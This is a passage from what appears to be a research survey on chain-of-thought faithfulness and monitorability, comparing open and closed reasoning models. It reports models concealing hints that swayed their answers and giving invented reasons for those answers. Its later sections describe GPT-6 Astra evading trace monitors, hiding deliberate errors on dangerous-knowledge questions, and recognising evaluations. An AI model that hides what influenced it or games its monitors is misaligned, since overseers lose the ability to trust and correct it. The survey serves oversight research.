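The same distinction weakens the evidence from the Putnam problems, because Claude may really have generalized from one failed case. In that case, the response is an accurate record of bad mathematics. Claude's claim of a careful examination is more suspicious, because nothing in the response supports it.

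### What reading alone cannot settle

Researchers can tell from outputs alone that two answers conflict, that an answer differs from the trace's conclusion, or that a derivation fails. Even when a trace is coherent, reading it doesn't establish that it produced the answer, because reasoning can precede an answer without causing it, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) points out.

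Some of the apparent planning in the small mathematics models was a habit of calculating toward the usual endpoint. Earlier researchers had noticed that such models calculate only the quantities a question requires, and had taken this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity, such as the salivary glands instead of the marsh's organs. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and nearly all the unnecessary steps led toward the answer to the original question.

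They also trained models on damaged traces. A model trained on traces with the words shuffled in roughly the first 30% of sentences solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. None of its traces passed the check, but they evidently helped, which nobody could have learned by reading them.

Editing traces, as researchers have done in other experiments, could also help explain R1's contradictory answers. Researchers could insert the same latitudes for Carson City and Cape May County into R1's traces for both questions and let it continue. If R1 still contradicted itself, differences in recall could not fully explain the contradiction. If the contradiction disappeared, the recalled facts would be the more likely cause, and the original traces might have been faithful.

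## What is lost when only the answer or a summary is shown

Most of the experiments on open models require the raw trace. Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI get the final answer and, at most, a summary of the reasoning. Researchers can estimate what those customers miss by comparing open models' traces with their answers.

### What the providers have shown since o1

From the start, OpenAI hid its models' reasoning traces from users. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its announcement of o1-preview on 12 September 2024, included a few chains of thought as examples but said that users would otherwise see only a model-generated summary. Developers who used o1 through the API (the interface that lets other software call a model) didn't get even the summary, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum.

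Google and Anthropic at first showed their models' reasoning traces. In early 2025, Chua and Evans could score those of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and METR and Arcuschin et al. later read those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both companies have since switched to summaries.

| Provider | Model | What a customer can see of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview (2024) | Summary in ChatGPT, nothing through the API |
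| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini (2025) | Summary |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (2025, open weights) | Raw trace |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 to Claude Opus 4.6 (2025–2026) | Summary by default |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | Nothing by default, summary on request |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash (2026) | Summary |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast (2025), through Google Cloud | Number of reasoning tokens |
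| xAI | Grok 4.3 (2026) | Summary |

Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought and that a different model writes the summaries. Customers pay for the full reasoning either way. The same is true at OpenAI, whose API reference also describes an encrypted copy of the reasoning that developers can send back in the next turn but can't read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, October 2026) recommends that model developers give raw traces to qualified outsiders, as some already do for selected evaluators.

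OpenAI originally hid its models' chains of thought partly to keep them faithful. It hoped to monitor them for signs that a model was manipulating its user, which works only if the model writes freely. OpenAI therefore didn't want to train the traces to follow company policy or please users, and it didn't want users to see traces without such training. DeepSeek restyled some of R1's example traces to appeal to users, which gives this argument some support. Developers have less reason to make a hidden trace appealing, but outsiders can't check whether it is any more faithful.

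OpenAI also mentioned competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean stopping other companies from training on its models' reasoning, and was unhappy with the decision to hide it. The worry is realistic, since a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes industrial-scale distillation through thousands of fake accounts, and warns that the resulting models could inherit Claude's capabilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

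The third reason is safety, which OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites for showing only summaries of o3's and o4-mini's reasoning. Davies and Bearman consider both this concern and the one about competitors legitimate, because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

OpenAI admitted in 2024 that hiding o1's trace had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it was teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

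### Hints in the trace and in the answer

An idea that would be useful to the user may not be the one that decided the answer. Young tested whether open models' answers mention the hints that influenced them, using the switched answers from the twelve-model study. A program searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "grader". On average across the twelve models, these words appeared in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. The table shows the eight models for which Young gives both figures in the text.

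| Model | Traces with hint words | Answers with hint words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, gpt-oss-120b and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think had the highest acknowledgment rates when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the traces, but someone who saw only the answers would rank them among the models that acknowledge least often.

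Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 cases by where the hint words appeared:

| | Answer has hint words | Answer has none |
|---|---|---|
| Trace has hint words | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Trace has none | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

When the answer contained hint words, the trace did too in 98.6% of cases. When the answer contained none, the trace still had them in 82% of cases, slightly below the 88% rate for all cases. So the absence of hint words in the answer is very weak evidence that the trace lacks them too.

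Of the 9,222 traces with hint words, 63% came with an answer that had none, so a monitor limited to answers would miss 63% of the cases in which the trace mentions the hint. Young gives this figure as 55.4%, but that is a share of all cases.

Young also points out that hint mentions found only in the trace outnumber those found only in the answer by 121 to 1. Much of this imbalance arises because traces mention hints much more often than answers do. Even if mentions in the two texts were statistically independent, the ratio would be about 15 to 1.

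The gap depends on the hint. Hint words appeared only in the trace in 72.2% of cases with the consistency hint, 62.7% with the unethical hint, and 38.7% with the professor hint. Models named the professor in both texts 58.8% of the time. This is compatible with Sonnet's low acknowledgment rate for the same hint, because Sonnet required more than a mention to count as acknowledgment.

### Short answers and invented reasons

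The 0.0% for gpt-oss-120b mostly reflects short answers rather than systematic concealment. Young read more than 60 cases and found that models with large gaps usually answered with a single letter. After the grader hint, gpt-oss-120b did this almost every time. The prompt had asked the models to select exactly one answer, so "B" was a complete reply without any explanation of why the model chose it.

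Showing only the answer can hide a lot of the reasoning behind it. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly worked out in its trace that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which made option A correct. It then noted that the answer key listed C and decided to follow it, but the user saw only "C".

However, answers aren't supposed to repeat everything in the trace. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) classified the steps in traces and final outputs. Steps that evaluate earlier work made up 18.8% of the traces and 5.4% of the final outputs. Nearly three quarters of the steps in the final outputs recalled facts or applied methods. The paper describes this as normal for a concise solution.

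The loss is more serious when the answer gives a different reason from the trace. In one question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, a hint favored option D. In its trace, R1 noted that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supports option B. In its answer, it defended D by arguing that diabetics produce more dilute urine, leaving fewer minerals to form crusts on the catheter. Young found no such argument in the trace. Someone who read only the answer would see a plausible medical argument without learning why R1 chose D. R1 repeats hints in its answers more often than most models do, so a high rate of mentions doesn't rule out cases like this. Young gives examples of invented reasons but doesn't estimate how common they are.

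Keyword matching is too crude to reliably measure the gap between how often traces and answers acknowledge a hint. Step-3.5-Flash answered the same question with D "as indicated by the provided answer key". The keywords for that hint were "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential", so the program would apparently count this answer as not acknowledging the hint. Young fairly objects that the answer hides how the key was obtained, but the answer does tell the user that the model relied on a key. The lists for other hints include "consistent", "source" and "sequence", which are common in scientific writing, and a long trace is much more likely than a short answer to contain one of these by accident. Both kinds of error would exaggerate the gap, although Young expects a better classifier to find more acknowledgments in both traces and answers and considers the net effect uncertain.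 Some answers may also be incomplete, since 27% of Step-3.5-Flash's responses hit the limit on output length.

Young suspects that the gap is a side effect of training that rewards only correct answers. Such training gives a model no reason either to make its answer match its trace or to hide the hint. But R1 and Qwen3.5-27B, which were both trained with GRPO, have two of the smallest gaps, so a reward for correctness can't be the whole explanation. There is also a little evidence of deliberate omission. In one trace, gpt-oss-120b planned not to state that option D was false "to avoid confusion", which Young calls active suppression. However, the model was planning to leave out a contradiction, not the hint.

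### What a summary may drop or add

A summary covers the reasoning, so it should preserve more of the trace than a one-letter answer does. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can still leave out hesitation and backtracking, make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, or add claims that the trace doesn't support. They did not test this.

Several findings from raw traces depend on details that a summary would omit if it reported only the facts and the conclusion. Macar and colleagues counted how often a model wrote "Wait". Arcuschin and colleagues found single invalid steps in long solutions, as well as doubts that never appeared in the final response.

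Studies that mix open and closed models face this problem. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classified 697 traces in which models miscounted. Some of those traces reached the right number before ending on a wrong one. The study warns that some providers supply a paraphrase of a hidden trace, so its categories describe only the text shown.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on a closed provider's summaries. It reports that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary, and that one summary covered only the formatting of the answer and none of the mathematics. The researchers were looking for such problems, so their examples don't show how common the problems are.

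No published study appears to have summarized an open model's traces and counted how many acknowledgments of a hint survive, so the loss that matters most for hint tests remains unmeasured. The experiment would be cheap, since Young has published thousands of traces with a judge's verdict on each. The result would fit a simple formula:

$$a_{\text{summary}} = s\,a + f\,(1 - a)$$

Here $a$ is the acknowledgment rate in the raw traces, $s$ is the share of acknowledgments that survive summarizing, and $f$ is the share of traces without an acknowledgment whose summaries add one. Suppose the summaries of a closed model acknowledge a hint 45% of the time. If $f$ is zero, the raw rate is at least 45%. It could be 45% with every acknowledgment surviving, or 75% with 60% surviving.

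A summary could also make a model look more faithful than its trace does, if it adds an acknowledgment that the trace lacks. In the planet example, a trace might mention the professor but present Saturn as an independent conclusion. The summary "weighs the professor's view and settles on Saturn" would then pass a test that the trace itself should fail.

An experiment on open traces would still need a stand-in for the provider's private summarizer, which the provider can change at any time. Summaries can also be missing. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply on the company's behalf confirms that o3 sometimes returns no summary, particularly when the request includes tools. A researcher who counted these missing summaries as failures to acknowledge would underestimate the acknowledgment rate, as with R1's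 empty think tags.

### Tests that are still possible on a closed model

| Test | Possible with ordinary customer access? |
|---|---|
| Does a planted hint change the answer? | Yes, with repeated runs |
| Does the model contradict itself on reversed questions? | Yes |
| Does the answer or summary acknowledge the hint? | Yes, but silence doesn't show that the raw trace was silent |
| Can a monitor detect a behavior from the summary? | Yes |
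| Does the raw trace acknowledge the hint? | No |
| Do cutting, altering or resampling parts of the trace change the answer? | No |
| How well does the model answer without a trace? | On some models |
| Do the activations reveal the answer early? | No |

Outsiders can therefore establish that a hint influenced a closed model and that the text shown to the user didn't disclose this, but not whether the model's full reasoning mentioned the hint. Davies and Bearman note that, for the same reason, outsiders can't reproduce the faithfulness scores that developers publish.

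Asking the model for its full reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Chua and Evans tried this with o1 and failed, and recent Claude models may refuse requests to reproduce their reasoning in the answer. Even if a model complied, its reply would be new text whose faithfulness would also need testing.

Editing the trace has become harder too. To force an early answer, researchers have to write the beginning of the model's reply themselves, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects such requests. Deleting the hint while keeping the trace, as Macar and colleagues did, is also harder because Anthropic's API now checks that earlier messages are unchanged when a customer sends encrypted reasoning back. The check, which Anthropic introduced to prevent distillation, applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026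 on four other models. Customers can have the mismatched reasoning dropped instead of getting an error, but then there is no trace left to test.

Xin recommends tracking how well models answer without a chain of thought, which requires a way to switch the reasoning off. xAI offers one for Grok 4.3. Anthropic doesn't for Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and Google Cloud lists Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro as models that always think. Claude sometimes skips its reasoning on simple requests, but researchers don't control which questions it answers this way, and they will tend to be the easy ones.

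The length of the hidden trace is often still available. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that each response reports its exact number of reasoning tokens, and Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* describes a similar count. Cornish and Rogers found that a hint could lead R1 to do less rechecking even when it didn't change the answer. If a closed model gave the same answers after a hint but consistently used fewer reasoning tokens, that would be evidence that the hint had affected its reasoning, though it wouldn't show whether the trace mentioned the hint.

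## The same tests run on open and closed models

Few studies run the same test on open and closed reasoning models, because most faithfulness tests need the raw trace. Outside researchers could briefly make such comparisons in early 2025, when Google and Anthropic still showed their models' raw traces. Since then, comparisons have come mainly from developers, who can read their own models' hidden traces, and from researchers who test the text that customers receive.

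### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

In 2025, Anthropic planted six types of hint in MMLU and GPQA questions and compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with DeepSeek-R1. According to Young, who later reused the six types, Claude acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. Anthropic could make this comparison because both models' full traces were available. Young measured a higher figure for R1 but tested only open models, so there is no equivalent figure for Claude.

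Since both models took the same test, their ranking is more trustworthy than either percentage. But each rate covers only the answers that a model switched, and the two models may have followed different hints. Suppose both models acknowledge each type of hint at the same rate, 80% for grader hints and 20% for professor hints. If grader hints account for 10% of one model's switched answers and 30% of the other's, their pooled rates are 26% and 38%. This 12-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between Claude and R1.

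Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Anthropic also found that further reinforcement learning on outcomes made traces modestly more faithful before the improvement levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces included a mention of this less than 2% of the time.

On other tests from this period, the closed models did slightly better than R1. In Chua and Evans's study, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking acknowledged the professor hint more often than R1, though it also credited the professor in many cases where its answer hadn't changed. When Arcuschin and colleagues asked questions in both directions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on contradicted itself less often than R1, but both rates were well below 1%.

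### Hint words in the models' replies

In December 2025, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* compared six closed and five open models on MMLU questions. Each prompt included an instruction to think step by step and a hint toward a wrong answer, given as either a metadata tag or a user's opinion. A program then searched the response for words related to the hint.

The closed models' rates ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the open models' from 3.3% for GLM-4.7 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B. R1 scored 32.3%. The unweighted averages are 22% for the closed models and 26% for the open ones. Without Qwen3-235B, which completed only 57 trials across three versions of the prompt, the open average falls to 18%. The two Claude models in the study differ by more than 41 points, so whether a model is open is a poor predictor of its score.

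These figures include responses in which the model ignored the hint, so they aren't acknowledgment rates. For closed models that hide their traces, the figures cover only the visible text, so a low score could reflect a short reply.

Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference overall (21.8%, versus 20.7% without the warning). Telling them to look for hints and report any they found raised the rate to 100% for every model. That result is weak evidence that the models reported real hints, because the keywords included "hint" and "notice", so a reply such as "I notice no hints" would have counted as a match. In a control experiment with no hints, the same instruction produced a match 68.2% of the time.

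The researcher also asked each model afterwards whether it had noticed a hint. All 11 answered yes at least 97% of the time, and the paper concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have found it by rereading the question when asked.

Models disclosed the influence much less often when it was in their own trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* inserted a thought into the trace and later asked the model why it had left an item off its list. R1 gave the inserted thought as its reason 35.3% of the time when the thought was plausible, but only 5.1% when it expressed hatred of humans. Researchers can question any closed model directly, but its replies are weak evidence of what influenced the original answer.

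### How well models control their traces

A developer can score its own models' hidden traces and compare the scores with those of open models. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities did this for controllability, which is how well a model can change the form or content of its trace when instructed to. For example, a model might be told to answer a question about planets without writing "Jupiter" in its trace. A model that can do this might also be able to keep evidence of misbehavior out of its trace.

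The CoT-Control test has more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, the 13 models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their traces. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

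Shivam lists the models in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, an article for Business Standard. Eight were closed: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five were open: R1, two sizes of Qwen3 and two sizes of gpt-oss. R1 had the lowest score, about 0.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the higher scores.

The scores for the two newer Claude models may not reflect their full traces. Anthropic gives customers summaries of the traces by default, and OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement whether the researchers scored the summaries or the full traces. If they scored summaries, a model could have written its whole trace in lowercase and still failed because the summarizer used capitals.

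R1's traces don't disclose everything, despite its low controllability score. In Anthropic's test, R1 failed to acknowledge the hint in 61% of cases. Low controllability mainly makes deliberate concealment less likely, and a model can leave out an influence even if it can't follow instructions about its trace.

Open models supplied much of the evidence about what affects controllability. In two open-weight families, larger models had somewhat more control, though the gains shrank as size increased. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced the score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, and promised to report it for future models.

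Its newer models soon scored much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these rates for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI compares traces of similar length because long ones are harder to control, which would otherwise favor models that write briefly. The new figures also leave out the tool-use and programming tasks and cover only question answering. They therefore aren't directly comparable with the range from March, but the comparison among the three models is sound.

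One instruction was to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether and how to comply, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly used symbols instead, and GPT-6 Astra alternated cases throughout a complete calculation. All three reached the right answer. Another instruction was to think about anything except the question, which asked which official had a certain nickname. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly, but its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and did not show how it found the answer.

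The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a similar jump. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instruction in 48% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 93%. The institute also found that control was weaker in longer traces, as it was in earlier models.

The system card gives no controllability scores for open models, but another study suggests that some of them also have considerable control. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, measured average compliance of 50.0% for GLM-5.2, 7.8% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. They used different tasks and gave partial credit, so GLM-5.2's score can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's. GLM-5.2's result does show that R1's near-zero score isn't typical of all open models.

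Qwen3-32B began 99.8% of its traces with "Okay," even when instructed, for example, to write in capitals or in Spanish. A low score may therefore partly reflect this fixed opening rather than a general inability to control the rest of the trace.

Some kinds of control are more worrying than others. Across twelve models, Van Deventer and colleagues found that those better at adding or restyling text were mostly more monitorable, while skill at leaving information out was sometimes associated with lower monitorability. Averaging over all instructions can hide this difference, although GPT-6 Astra's increase appeared in all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reports.

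Correlations can't show what happens when one model gains more control. In November 2026, Yong, Arnav and colleagues found in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* that making an open model's trace more controllable can reduce what the trace reveals.

### Removing steps from an explanation

Researchers can also ask a model to explain its answer in steps, then remove a step and see whether the answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this with 16 open and closed models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They call an answer rigid if it stays the same whatever happens to the steps.

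Their measure has two parts. Necessity is how often removing one sentence changes the answer. Sufficiency is how often a single sentence, shown alone, is enough to recover it. They combine the two into a score called step-level reasoning capacity (SLRC):

$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

When labeling short reviews as positive or negative, the 32-billion-parameter R1 model had a necessity of 39.8% and a sufficiency of 44.3%, so its score was 0.398 × (1 − 0.443), or 0.22. The table gives the necessity figures for eleven of the models.

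| Model | Access | Reviews | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Closed | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | – | 53.7% |
| Grok 4, reasoning on | Closed | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| R1, 70 billion | Open | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| R1, 32 billion | Open | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Open | 6.4% | 88.7% |
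| MiniMax-M2.5 | Open | 37.1% | 28.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 0.3% | 10.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Open | 16.5% | 1.4% |

Basu and Chakraborty distinguish three patterns. In genuine reasoning, writing out steps improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In scaffolding, writing out steps helps, but removing any one rarely changes the answer. In decoration, neither the steps as a whole nor any single step makes much difference. They call most of the general-purpose models' reasoning decorative, including that of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus.

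For the closed models, however, these steps were almost certainly not the native reasoning traces. The test needs only API access, and OpenAI's API doesn't return o4-mini's raw trace. Even gpt-oss-120b, whose trace is open, seems to have been tested only on its visible reply. Basu and Chakraborty report that it answered 62% of medical questions with a single token, leaving no steps to test. In Young's study, the same model's median trace on multiple-choice questions was 951 tokens long.

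When researchers remove a sentence from a visible explanation, a reasoning model can work through the question again in its hidden trace before answering. The visible steps would then look unnecessary even if the model couldn't have answered without the hidden reasoning. On 486 medical questions, removing a step changed Claude Opus's answer less than 2% of the time. This is evidence that the answer didn't depend on individual sentences of the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the answer depended on Claude's hidden reasoning.

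The highest scores are suspicious for a different reason. On the reviews, o4-mini recovered its answer from a single sentence only 1.6% of the time. With two possible answers, guessing would have recovered it about half the time. A rate this far below chance suggests many replies were blank or unreadable and the program counted them as changed answers, which would also inflate o4-mini's necessity score.

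The same problem may affect the evidence that some models depend on written steps. When Basu and Chakraborty asked for an immediate answer, Kimi-K2.5 labeled only 3% of the reviews correctly, and 0% in a follow-up with the original prompt and two stricter versions. They take this to mean that Kimi can't do the task without writing steps. But guessing should still have got about half of the reviews right. The scores would be this low if a limit on output length cut Kimi off during its reasoning, or if it failed to return an answer for some other reason.

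Basu and Chakraborty attribute genuine reasoning to reinforcement learning, citing o4-mini and the two R1 models. But R1 models of these sizes must be distillations, which DeepSeek trained only by imitation. Basu and Chakraborty also group gpt-oss-120b with general-purpose models, although Young lists it as trained with reinforcement learning. xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok 4, so they classify it as lacking reinforcement learning based on its behavior in the test. Grok's low score therefore isn't independent evidence for their theory.

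The distillations' scores of over 90% in mathematics also conflict with experiments by von Recum and colleagues and by Jia and Mu, in which R1 distillations usually still reached the right answer after their written steps were damaged. Removing a sentence is a different edit from inserting an error, but the gap is large enough to justify checking the individual replies.

### Where the open and closed results overlap

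The table shows results from tests that included both open and closed models. The figures for reversed questions cover only reasoning models, with Claude's thinking turned on.

| What the test measured | Date | Open models | Closed models | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment of a professor hint (Chua and Evans) | 2025 | 47% (QwQ preview), 59% (R1) | 68% (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | R1 and Gemini, within their margins of error |
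| Acknowledgment of six types of hint (Anthropic) | 2025 | 39% (R1) | 25% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | None, but only one model of each kind |
| Contradictions on reversed questions (Arcuschin and colleagues) | 2025, revised 2026 | 0.37% (R1), 4.50% (probably QwQ-32B) | 0.04–0.25% | R1 and some closed models, within their margins of error |
| Hint words in the response (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*) | December 2025 | 3.3–57.1% | 2.0–48.5% | Nearly the whole range |
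| Instructions followed in the trace (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 0.1% (R1) to at most 15.4% | At most 15.4% | Both groups low, R1 lowest |
| Mathematics answers changed by removing a sentence (Basu and Chakraborty) | March 2026 | 1.4–92.5% | 4.8–87.5% | Nearly the whole range |

In the two tests with the widest ranges, results varied far more within the open and closed groups than between them. Both tests relied on visible text, so the overlap may reflect how models write replies more than how they reason. The hint tests that compared raw traces from open and closed models suggest smaller differences, but each included only one closed reasoning model.

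One open model can be a poor proxy for the rest. R1 was ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in acknowledging hints, slightly behind it on reversed questions, and last of 13 in controllability. On reversed questions, the gap between QwQ and R1 was much larger than the gap between R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A study with only one open model would therefore have found open models much less consistent than closed ones if it used QwQ, but little difference if it used R1.

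## When a result on an open model supports a claim about a closed one

Outsiders can rarely read a closed model's raw trace, so they often argue from open models instead. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 failed to acknowledge a professor's influence in 41% of switched answers. Someone might conclude that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, hides such influences about as often. That argument needs four premises:

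1. The test measures faithfulness.
2. The closed model shares whatever caused the result.
3. Both models' traces were under similar pressure in training.
4. Differences in capability and architecture don't matter.

Training pressure, capability and architecture are parts of the cause, but they should each have a separate premise because R1 and the closed models of 2026 probably differ most in these respects.

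### Possibility, frequency and mechanism

A result on an open model most easily supports the claim that a failure is possible. One well-controlled case on R1 is enough to show that a reasoning model can follow a professor's opinion without mentioning it in the trace. The same case makes the failure plausible in a particular closed model, unless something known about that model would prevent it, but only a test on the closed model can confirm it.

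A conclusion about how often the failure happens needs all four premises, along with the same questions, hints and judge. Results from one open model don't meet this standard even for another open model. In Young's hint test, acknowledgment rates ranged from 56% to 90% across open models on identical questions. R1's rate would have predicted QwQ-32B's poorly, and there is no reason to expect it to predict Astra's any better.

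A conclusion about a mechanism can carry over from an open model to a closed one even if they follow hints at very different rates, as long as the cause is the same in both. For example, Macar and colleagues found that a hint can bias many small choices in a trace, which could be true of both models. Finding the effect in several unrelated model families would help show a shared cause, and so would a prediction that someone could test on the closed model. Most of the studies that looked for mechanisms used R1's small distillations, which learned by imitation and so are quite different from a frontier model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning.

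### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

In its system card, OpenAI states that Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The tests behind this statement give a monitor the trace, the actions or both, and ask it a question about what the model did. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate) with the share of other cases that it correctly clears (the true negative rate):

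$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

When the monitor had only the trace, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces that often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed at longer trace lengths.

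In one of the developer's tests, a health query included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a reason that looked independent of it. Hint tests found the same failure in R1, so there is now direct evidence that it also happens in Astra. The details would have been hard to predict. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, even though Astra's traces were less informative.

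OpenAI also tested whether Astra could evade monitors. It told the model to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was present, the model wrote much less, and at the highest effort settings some successful attacks had no trace. In another test, OpenAI told its models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. The trace monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

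However, neither model could hide work that it had to write down. OpenAI asked them to secretly solve hard mathematics problems, which took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, while doing a programming task. Whenever Astra solved one, a monitor that saw both its trace and its actions detected it. METR had found something similar in two Claude models and the open Qwen3-235B, so the rule that necessary work appears in the trace has held for both open and closed models.

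Models can now do more work without writing it out. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra competition mathematics problems and asked for the answer immediately. Astra solved half of the problems that take people about 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved half of those that take people about 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. But if the figure is roughly right, Astra may not need to write anything to solve a problem that R1 can solve only by writing out its reasoning.

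Newer models may also undermine the first premise, that the test measures faithfulness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. An exam question with an answer key in its metadata looks much like a test. A model that recognizes the test might mention the key for that reason, and its acknowledgment rate would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Researchers could check for this by separately scoring the traces that mention a test, but they would miss cases where the model recognizes the test without saying so.

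The trend continued with OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to its system card, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of recognizing evaluations. Mowshowitz adds that monitors that saw the actions as well as the trace could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

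### Anthropic's and Google's disclosures

Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's, particularly about its Mythos models. The company reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its trace than Claude Mythos Preview, at least with the most effective prompt. But in internal audits, Anthropic finds less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models.

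Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it considers the traces legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. It also found that Argon has no more control over its traces than Gemini 3.1 Pro when they are equally long. This is less reassuring than it sounds because Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any other current model, as Cheng (2026) points out in an October 2026 post in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Cheng adds that nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released because the test didn't exist yet.

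These three developers use different tests, so their reports don't show whose traces are the least monitorable. But all three report a change in the same direction, so a model from January 2025 is an uncertain stand-in for any of their models.

### Recurrent depth

R1 passes each token once through a long stack of processing blocks, each with its own weights. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs the token through some or all of its blocks more than once before producing the next token. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026. It runs all of its 22 blocks twice, so each token goes through 44 rounds of processing, but the model stores weights for only 22 blocks.

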